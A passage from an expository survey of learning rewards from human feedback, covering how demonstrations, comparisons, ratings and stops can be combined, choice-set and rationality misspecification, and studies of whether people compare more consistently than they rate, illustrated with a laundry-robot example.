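Comparing routes 2 and 4 doesn't help distinguish the two owners. The answer is easy, but both owners would give it equally often. Demonstrating route 2 with every route open doesn't help either, because route 2 is a compromise that each owner would choose by mistake equally often.

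This changes if a chair blocks route 3. Route 2 is then the best option left for an owner who cares about the rug, whereas an owner in a hurry could still have chosen route 1. The owner makes the same movement with or without the chair, so the robot can't know what to learn from it without knowing which other routes were available.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on the other pieces, the system can multiply their probabilities, even when the pieces are of different kinds. Nobody has to decide in advance how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. For example, picking route 3 over route 1 favours sparing the rug by 7.39 to 1, and demonstrating route 2 past the chair favours it by 2.35 to 1. Together they favour it by 17.4 to 1, which is a belief of 0.95.

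Jeon and colleagues studied a robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer's hand-written reward produced good paths in two training settings, but so did many other rewards, some of which would have taken the arm too close to the person or the table in two new settings. Adding one improved path and one comparison as feedback left only rewards that produced the right path in all four settings.

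A robot can use the same formula to calculate which kind of query it should expect to learn most from. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons later. This result supports the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand for Atari.

With real robots, a choice set containing every possible trajectory is unmanageable. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey replace it with a few alternatives close to what the person did. Their software slightly distorts the person's demonstration or correction and trains a neural network to give the original a higher reward than the distorted copies. Rankings of the robot's own attempts train the same network. People can give any of these kinds of feedback in any order, and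 the designer doesn't have to list the relevant features beforehand.

In simulations and a user study, the robot learned more accurately than robots using earlier methods, particularly when its designers had not anticipated the task. Participants also preferred working with it. The method assumes that a person's movement is better than slightly different ones, which is doubtful when someone is steering a heavy arm for the first time.

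In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) take a similar short cut by treating demonstrations as comparisons in which the demonstration beats random behaviour. Both projects replace a choice among all possible trajectories with a choice between a few, and turn much of the feedback into comparisons.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original idea of multiplying probabilities. Baur, Metz and colleagues object that Mehta and Losey add separate losses together, and that the influence of each loss depends on design decisions such as how often to sample each kind of feedback. Their method trains one network to estimate the reward and its uncertainty. A separate formula for each kind of feedback gives the probability of what the person did, and training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

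Baur and colleagues tested simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Using all four together gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments. It also beat training a separate reward model on each kind and averaging them. Some of the benefit came from having more feedback in total. When they held the total fixed in small grid worlds, using a single informative kind often worked better than using a mix.

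A designer who multiplies the probabilities from different kinds of feedback still has to weigh each kind against the others, by choosing its β. A choice between routes 1 and 3 shifts the odds by a factor of e^(2β), which is 7.39 when β is 1 and 1.22 when β is 0.1. If the designer sets β too high for demonstrations, the demonstrations will count for too much.

### Learning from the kind of feedback

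A person who can switch a robot off can often push it as well. If they use the switch, they have also decided not to push, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this decision, which they call a meta-choice, is evidence too.

In the laundry example, switching the robot off on route 1 raised its belief that the owner wants the rug spared to 0.81. Suppose the owner could also have pushed the robot onto route 3. An owner who cared about the rug would most likely have pushed it, while one in a hurry would most likely have let it run. Either owner would switch it off with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 7.39), or 0.107, so the belief stays at 0.50. The robot should look for another explanation of why the owner stopped it.

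Jeon and colleagues model feedback as a choice in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, then an option within it, and each stage has its own β. They tested the model in simulations where a person guiding a robot past lava could either correct its path or switch it off. When every possible correction still led through lava, switching off was the better choice, and a robot that took the alternatives into account became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the path instead, the robot learned more about the importance of reaching the goal.

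The extra inference backfires when people don't choose this way. When the simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed they had picked it for a reason, the robot's beliefs went badly wrong. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for such people. They also acknowledge that effort affects the choice, since somebody may press a button only because the arm is too heavy to push. In most labelling projects, the employer decides what to ask for, so the kind of feedback is no evidence of what the labeller wants.

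### Options the person never had

If the robot hadn't known about the chair in front of route 3, it would have missed some evidence, keeping its belief at 0.50 instead of raising it to 0.70. Other mistakes about the choice set are worse. Suppose an owner who wants the rug spared thinks only of routes 1 and 4, and demonstrates route 1. A robot that knew this would lower its belief from 0.50 to 0.36, but one that assumed the owner had considered all four routes would lower it to 0.12.

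*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing a larger, cheaper packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it interprets a demonstration using the wrong choice set. In four simulated grid worlds containing lava, a simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them. The researchers compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned if it had known the right set.

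| The robot's assumed choice set | Could the person have given the best demonstration? | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the mistake helped. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and is equally likely to have either set.

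In every row the median loss was zero, so most mistakes did no harm. The average of 2.059 in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. They happened when the person had only bad options and picked the least bad, but the set of options the robot assumed contained nothing worse. In one such case, the demonstration was the longest path in that set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long paths and lava, when the person disliked both.

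Freedman and colleagues drew most of these sets at random, which real people don't do. In a more realistic test, the person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and considered only paths that finished there, overlooking one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that path, and lost 0.666.

Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large choice set. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the opposite for robots that assist people with disabilities. These users differ greatly in the movements they can make, and the paper argues that a robot should underestimate their options.

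In the laundry example, neither policy is always safe. The robot was wrong to assume all four routes when the owner had thought of only two. But if it wrongly believed a chair was blocking route 3, it would raise its belief to 0.70 after a demonstration of route 2, even though that demonstration was uninformative. The right policy depends on whether the people giving feedback are more likely to have fewer or more options than the designer imagines.

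The robot can sometimes detect the mistake. If a person does something outside the assumed choice set, the set must be wrong, and the robot can act cautiously or ask. Freedman and colleagues also suggest checking the set with the person. Comparisons mostly avoid the problem because the person sees both options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an unstated choice set lets a person choose among far more options than anybody could display, but requires the system to guess what those options were.

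### Mistakes of the wrong kind

The formula also assumes that the more reward a mistake loses, the less often people make it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the formula as widely used and useful, but say it has critics. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize it in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, whose title uses the formula's technical name.

Lindner and El-Assady argue that feedback depends on the person, the setting and the moment. The formula has a single number, β, to account for all three. An expert may be able to give a nearly perfect demonstration, while a novice can only judge one. A doctor is likely to check an AI system's output more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant. People also learn, get tired and lose interest, so their answers may follow a different pattern by the end of a session.

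Simon's idea of settling for good enough shows which formula to use if the average shortfall is all we know about a person's mistakes. Often we know more, so the idea doesn't answer the objection. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a model that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short period. The model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard formula did. The paper concludes that if a formula can't explain what people do when we know their reward, we can't use it to work out their reward from what they do. The paper leaves learning rewards with the new model to later work.

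Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models to keep learning manageable, and that realistic ones would probably make it harder. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with known biases to test how much harm the simple formula does. They compared a robot that assumed a β of 1 with one that first estimated β from the person's behaviour.

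Estimating β helped with short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards, and with people who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. When people with both biases gave the demonstrations, a robot that assumed a β of 1 lost 37% of the improvement over random behaviour that it would have achieved by knowing the true reward. The loss was 11% with an estimated β and 5% with an exact model of the biases. The formula didn't describe these people accurately, but it was a tolerable approximation with a suitable β.

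Fitting β didn't help with optimists, who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The β that best fitted an optimist pursuing one goal often didn't fit the same optimist pursuing another. When the optimism was extreme, the formula didn't match the person's behaviour well under any candidate reward.

### A different β for each kind

Ghosal and colleagues were mainly concerned that demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. Earlier work had usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback.

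Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose the laundry robot's owner wants the rug spared but picks route 1 over route 3 by accident. The robot's belief that the owner wants the rug spared then falls from 0.50 to 0.45 with β at 0.1, to 0.12 with β at 1, and to about two in a billion with β at 10. If the owner never makes mistakes, the right reward still comes out most likely when β is too low, but the robot takes longer to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of both points and advise designers to err on the low side.

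The right β also affects which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were erratic, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator may choose any of many uninformative options, which a comparison can leave out. So the order Jeon and colleagues recommended based on their simulations, demonstrations first and then comparisons, isn't always best.

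In another simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three chose its questions badly, and using the correct values to choose them made a large difference.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, using a grid of coloured tiles. They told each person how much each colour was worth and asked for 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five sets of values. To make the demonstrations hard, they had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

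To learn each set of values, the robot used a β estimated from the person's feedback on the other four sets. With demonstrations, this gave better results than setting β to 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

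The study confirms that a single β doesn't fit every type of feedback, though the researchers had built in the difference in difficulty between types. β is also easier to estimate for people following values they have been given than for people with their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to estimate β well in practice remains an open question. They also left out the time and effort each type of feedback takes.

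If a project collects several kinds of feedback, some errors in β may not matter much. Baur and colleagues made their simulated people less reliable than the system assumed. When the comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than assumed, a system learning from all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance in two of the grid worlds. When the demonstrations were less reliable, it kept only 38% to 50%. A designer with time to calibrate only one kind of feedback should therefore probably choose demonstrations.

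### Ratings don't fit

When an editor gives draft A 2 out of 5, the choice set seems to be the scores from 1 to 5. The problem is in the grounding. Metz and colleagues, who set out how six kinds of feedback fit Jeon and colleagues' scheme, ground every score to the trajectory the person is rating, so a 2 and a 5 for draft A would both stand for draft A.

All five options then have the same reward, so the formula gives each a probability of 1/5, whatever the editor wants. By Bayes' rule, the system's beliefs don't change, however many ratings it receives.

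For ratings, Metz and colleagues add a separate condition that the reward must equal the score, and they train by regression instead of using the formula. Regression is a sensible way to learn from ratings, but it does not follow from treating a rating as a choice that maximises reward. The section on which type of feedback trains the better model describes their experiments.

A different grounding doesn't solve the problem. If each score stood for a typical draft of that quality, so that a 2 meant a poor draft and a 5 an excellent one, an editor who wanted the highest reward would tend to give every draft a 5. Jeon and colleagues treat punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person had expected. That works when there are only two responses, but it is hard to see which trajectory a 3 would stand for.

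The underlying difficulty is that an editor who rates a draft isn't trying to get a better draft. They are trying to report how good this one is. We could still describe the rating as a choice if we assumed that the editor wanted to be accurate:

P(score) is proportional to e^(−β × (score − reward)²)

If scores can take any value, finding the most likely rewards under this formula is the same as minimising squared error, so regression does treat the rater as an imperfect chooser. But this rater maximises accuracy instead of reward, which contradicts the central assumption of reward-rational choice.

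Baur and colleagues stop treating ratings as choices. They use a formula like the one Afsharrad and colleagues used for grades such as "slightly better", with one band of rewards for each score. The bands can differ in width, so the step from 1 to 2 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. For stops, Baur and colleagues use a formula in which the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate.

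Their system can still multiply the evidence from ratings and stops with the evidence from comparisons and demonstrations, because it only needs a formula for the probability of each piece of feedback given the reward. Reward-rational choice is just one source of such formulas. Jeon and colleagues expected their scheme to cover many kinds of feedback, but not all.

Like the Bradley–Terry formula, reward-rational choice does not determine the zero point of the reward. In the laundry example, adding 10 to the reward of every option, including switching the robot off, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Ratings could supply the zero point, but they fit reward-rational choice less well than any other kind of feedback.

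## Do people compare more consistently than they rate?

Ratings can supply the missing zero point only if people use the scale consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they had found that people use rating scales inconsistently, but they published no measurements. Other researchers have measured consistency, mostly on translations and images, with mixed results.

### Why comparing should be steadier

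The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of comparative judgment in 1927. In his model, every item has a quality, and a person choosing between two items perceives the difference in quality plus a random error that follows a normal curve. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same structure but uses a slightly different curve for the error.

To see why a comparison might be steadier, suppose an editor's rating of a draft is

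score = a + b × quality + error

where a is the editor's leniency and b is how widely they spread their scores. Two editors who see exactly the same quality will give different scores if they differ in a or b. A comparison depends only on which draft has the higher quality, so a cancels out and b doesn't affect the order. Leniency also cancels out of the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's labellers gave, but the spread does not.

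Comparing doesn't remove every source of disagreement. If one editor cares most about accuracy and another about brevity, they will disagree in either format.

If a comparison is only two ratings and a subtraction, asking people for numbers and putting them in order would lose nothing. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Of the 100 participants in each task, some estimated numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, and the others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons by putting neighbouring answers in order.

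| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when researchers ordered people's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors on every task, so people evidently don't compare by scoring both items and subtracting. But Shah and colleagues counted two equal estimates as half an error, which penalises people who give round numbers. The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. These tasks are the most similar to judging a chatbot's response, and their gaps are only 5 and 2 points.

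### Measuring agreement

Two editors who choose between drafts by tossing coins will agree half the time. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ corrects agreement for chance, so it is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.214/0.5, or 0.428, which researchers conventionally call moderate. κ ranged from 0.348 for reports on the arts to 0.503 for reports on law and regulation.

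Cohen's kappa is for two people, and calculates chance agreement from how often each of them gives each answer. Fleiss's kappa is for larger groups, and uses the group's overall frequencies instead. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is very common. Two editors who each approve 90% of drafts at random will agree on 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

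Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference between scores. Suppose one editor gives drafts C, A and B scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They differ by 2 on every draft, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between two of the six scores picked at random is also 4, so α is 1 − 4/4, or 0. But both editors put the drafts in the same order, so α would have been 1 if we had asked them to compare the drafts instead.

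The usual remedy is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Both editors' scores then become −1, 0 and 1, and α rises from 0 to 1. Ratings can therefore look less consistent than comparisons only because the researchers didn't standardise them.

### Students judging translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had two systems translate German sentences from TED talks into English. They kept the 400 pairs of translations that differed most in quality, according to an automatic measure, and least in length. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen people compared the pairs and could say they had no preference. The researchers showed a quarter of the material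 twice to see whether people gave the same answers again.

| Krippendorff's α | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, with ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between a person's first and second answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent people only | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Between people, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

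Different people agreed about equally well when comparing and when rating. Standardising the ratings produced a statistically significant improvement, and comparisons have no equivalent step. The last two rows also use standardised ratings.

People agreed with themselves more when comparing than when rating, as Thurstone's theory suggests, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). This doesn't show that the two formats are equally consistent, because self-agreement varied so much from person to person that a study would need about 55 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

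The effects of filtering suggest that ratings and comparisons have different sources of error. More people were inconsistent with themselves when rating, so removing those people improved the ratings more than the comparisons. Errors in the comparisons came more from particular pairs, and removing the most disputed items improved the comparisons more. However, the cutoff for self-consistency was 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons, and removing disputed items is bound to increase agreement.

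The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring the two 5.7 and 4.8 out of 10 for ease. Those who rated found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble with translations that were similar, or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Using only the most self-consistent raters brought no further gain. The researchers conclude that ratings are easier to learn from, but human consistency probably isn't the reason, because replacing the students' answers with automatic scores gave almost the same results (28.2 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons).

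### Experts judging paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the same 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting use both formats. Five specialists were assigned to each of three categories, with 50 paintings per category. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Two days later, they began comparing 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five dimensions.

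Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into comparisons so that they could measure agreement the same way for both formats. A painting rated 4 beat one rated 2, and two paintings rated 4 tied. Fleiss's κ was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of the real comparisons and 28.7% of the converted ones.

The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for its levels at any time. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

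The coarseness of the scale may explain some of the gap between the two values of κ. An expert who gives nearly every painting a 1 or a 5 will produce many ties between paintings they could easily tell apart. Differences in leniency between experts can't explain the gap, because the conversion compares each expert's scores only with that expert's other scores.

Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on how well the experts agreed in their full rankings of the paintings, which were computed from each expert's judgments. Kendall's W, which measures this agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. However, each painting's place in a ranking was based on about 24 judgments when the experts compared and only one when they rated. They spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 rating. The κ values are a fairer test because they measure agreement on individual judgments.

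The experts also always rated the paintings before comparing them. Having already studied each one may have made their comparisons more consistent, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their participants differed. Kreutzer and colleagues tested each format on a different small group of students, so differences between the groups could easily hide a difference between the formats. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using the same experts for both formats.

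The studies also counted disagreements differently. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated α from the raw ratings, so a harsh rater reduces agreement, but two slightly different ratings count as only a small disagreement. After Zhao and colleagues' conversion, harshness no longer matters, but a tie from one rater and a narrow win from another count as a complete disagreement.

The subject matter may be important too. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) also studied translation in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, but they used professionals, and the same three people judged each translation in every format. When the translators marked the errors in one translation at a time and the researchers calculated scores from the marks, α was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When the translators chose the better of two translations,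 α was 0.24 for both. These gains are tiny, and the judgments of single translations were made a year earlier than the rest.

Agreement improved more when the professional translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both, with α at 0.25 and 0.36. They also marked errors that appeared in both translations more consistently. In Chinese to English, they marked such errors in the same place 68% of the time, up from 27%.

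Comparisons have had clearer advantages outside translation. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged videos of computer-generated gestures, and inter-rater reliability was significantly higher for comparisons (0.77) than for ratings (0.62). *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight people judging how well captions matched images agreed more on average when comparing than when rating. This may be because someone judging a translation always has the original sentence as a standard, while someone judging a gesture has nothing similar unless they see another gesture.

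If people compare more consistently than they rate, giving raters a reference to compare against should make their ratings more consistent. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that when people judged a chatbot's replies, scores given relative to a reference were more reliable than either ordinary ratings or picking the best and worst of several replies. A score relative to a reference is partly a comparison, but it still indicates how good each reply is.

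Song, Riley and colleagues recount how the formats for evaluating translation systems have changed. Researchers used five-point scales in 2006 and switched to rankings in 2007 to improve agreement between raters. By 2016 they were using scores from 0 to 100, which are reliable when each translation gets at least 15 judgments. In 2021 they moved to marking individual errors.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

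People may rate one response higher but choose the other when comparing them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected 1-to-7 ratings of 1,000 chatbot responses and comparisons of the same responses in 500 pairs, then checked whether the higher-rated response in each pair had also won the comparison.

| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
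| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement is still poor. Given how the answers were distributed, chance alone would produce agreement on about 33% of pairs, so κ is about 0.11.

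The format may not be responsible for all of this. Thirteen workers rated the responses and another 13 compared them, so the figures reflect differences between people as well as between formats. Differences between people can be large. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others and found that they matched 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half a match.

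In another test, workers saw both responses together and rated each one. These ratings disagreed with the ratings of single responses on 58% of pairs, almost as often as the comparisons did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two responses together. In one case, workers who compared two responses preferred one because it was dense with information, while those who rated it marked it down for the same reason. But the study didn't repeat the ratings of single responses with new workers, so we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

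The contradiction also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. People then judged the chosen responses against those of another chatbot. When people compared responses, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated responses, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0. A developer who tests a system with the same format used to train it may therefore overestimate the benefit of that format.

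### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no stable preference, whatever the feedback format. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. People often answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to be helpful or don't want to seem ignorant.

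Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing question.
- A genuine preference remains fairly stable over time and when the question is reworded.

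Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call the greeting scores a non-attitude. They call the Kanye West scores a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

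Researchers examined 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they chose these cases for being inconsistent, the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges a person could reasonably have a preference about.

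The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. More consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. But filtering out the least consistent people could also remove a more permissive view that some of them really hold.

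Defenders of the usual methods can reply that unstable answers still contain information. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a mild preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object to treating an answer the same way when it only reflects the wording of the question or when the person has no preference.

All their own data are scores, so those data don't show that comparisons have the same problem. The person who gave a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 might reliably prefer it to a rude reply, in which case the problem would be the scale. But if that person had to choose between two equally friendly greetings, the choice would probably be as arbitrary as the scores.

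### Close calls, ties and order

Comparisons are least reliable when two outputs are about equally good. If a person picks the better draft with probability p, and their mistakes on different occasions are independent, the chance that they give the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two judgments of the same pair have a 91% chance of agreeing if one response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, 61% if it is 1 higher, and 50% if the rewards are equal. The agreement that a study reports therefore depends heavily on which pairs its researchers chose. Agreement could fall as chatbots improve, even if people judge as carefully as before, because more pairs will contain two good responses.

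In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 pairs. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward models only on the pairs with a strong preference.

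Ratings can be more consistent than comparisons when two items are close in quality. A rater can give two good drafts a 4 every time, even if they could never say consistently which is better.

Adding a tie option to comparisons brings back a private scale, because each person has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Individual painting experts called between 0% and 25.7% of their comparisons ties, and those who used more ties tended to agree less with the group. People also don't always choose a tie when they should. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and AI judgments of responses in many languages, found that people picked a winner in 53% of the pairs where both responses contained made-up information.

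The order of the options can also influence a comparison. *PARIKSHA* repeated a tenth of its pairs with the two responses swapped, and the answers matched more than 90% of the time on average. It notes that earlier studies found stronger order effects. Randomising the order stops a preference for one side from favouring either system, but it still leaves some noise in individual answers.

### An experiment that would decide it

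On current evidence, comparisons are more consistent than ratings when one output is clearly better, when the quality being judged is hard to define, or when people use the rating scale differently and nobody can correct for it. A company that gets one rating from each of a million users can't correct for these differences, because standardising requires many ratings from the same person. When each member of a small team rates hundreds of outputs and has good reference examples, ratings can be about as consistent as comparisons. Ratings may be more consistent than comparisons when most outputs are about equally good, but nobody has tested this directly.

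A better experiment would have at least 55 people both rate and compare the same chatbot responses. Half would rate first and half would compare first, and they would spend equal time on each. The pairs would range from nearly equal to very different, and people would rate on both a five-point scale and a finer one, to show how much the coarseness of the scale matters. NVIDIA's matched test wasn't designed to cover all of this.

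Some responses should contain planted errors, because agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. People who always chose the longer response would agree with each other perfectly and still miss a wrong dose in a medical answer.

Every participant should then repeat both tasks a few weeks later, which would provide the baseline missing from Bansal and colleagues' study. If a person's ratings contradict their comparisons no more often than their answers within each format change between sessions, the disagreement between formats is only noise. If the contradictions are more frequent than that, people are judging different things when they rate and when they compare, and making either format more consistent would not make the two agree.

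## How much does one answer reveal, and what does it cost?

Whether a kind of feedback is worth collecting depends on how much each answer reveals and how long it takes to give, as well as on how consistent the answers are. An editor could compare drafts very consistently but reveal little with each choice, or write demonstrations that reveal a great deal but take an hour each. To compare these options, we can measure what an answer reveals in bits. A bit is a unit from information theory, equal to the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

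If a system gives the candidate reward functions the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

The laundry robot began with a probability of 0.50 for each kind of owner, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. When the owner picked route 3 over route 1, the probability it gave to the owner wanting the rug spared rose to 0.88 and its uncertainty fell to 0.53 bits, so the answer revealed 0.47 bits.

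An answer can also make the robot less certain. If its belief is at 0.88 and the owner then picks route 1 over route 3, the belief falls back to 0.50. But uncertainty never rises on average over the answers a person might give, and researchers define the information in a query as the average drop in uncertainty.

### Ceilings and mistakes

On average, an answer can't carry more bits than log₂ of the number of possible answers.

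| Feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Demonstration of one of the four laundry routes | 4 | 2 |
| Rating out of 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of four drafts | 24 | 4.6 |
| Demonstration: a 30-word summary, with 1,000 plausible words at each position | 1,000³⁰ | 299 |

The ceiling in the last row is misleading because most of those 299 bits concern phrasing rather than what the editor values. An answer also can't reveal more than there is to learn, and the laundry robot had only 1 bit to learn. A rating reaches its ceiling only if the rater uses all five scores equally often. One of Zhao and colleagues' painting experts gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of cases, so that expert's ratings carry at most 1.8 bits each.

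Mistakes lower these figures sharply. If an editor picks the better of two drafts with probability p, whichever one it is, a comparison carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| How often the editor is right | Most a comparison can carry |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 79% | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.03 |

It takes at least six answers from an editor who is right 75% of the time to learn as much as from one perfect answer. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on about 67% of pairs of news summaries. If each labeller was equally likely to pick the better summary on every pair, and their mistakes were independent, they would have been right about 79% of the time, only slightly more often than the editor. Each choice would then have given about a quarter of a bit of information.

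Ratings suffer from mistakes too, but a rating can carry more information than a comparison. On a five-point scale, a rater who gives the right score only half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, still provides 0.32 bits per rating. Ratings can therefore be more informative than comparisons even when they are less consistent. Differences in leniency between raters lower the figure further if the system can't correct for them.

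### How an answer narrows the possible rewards

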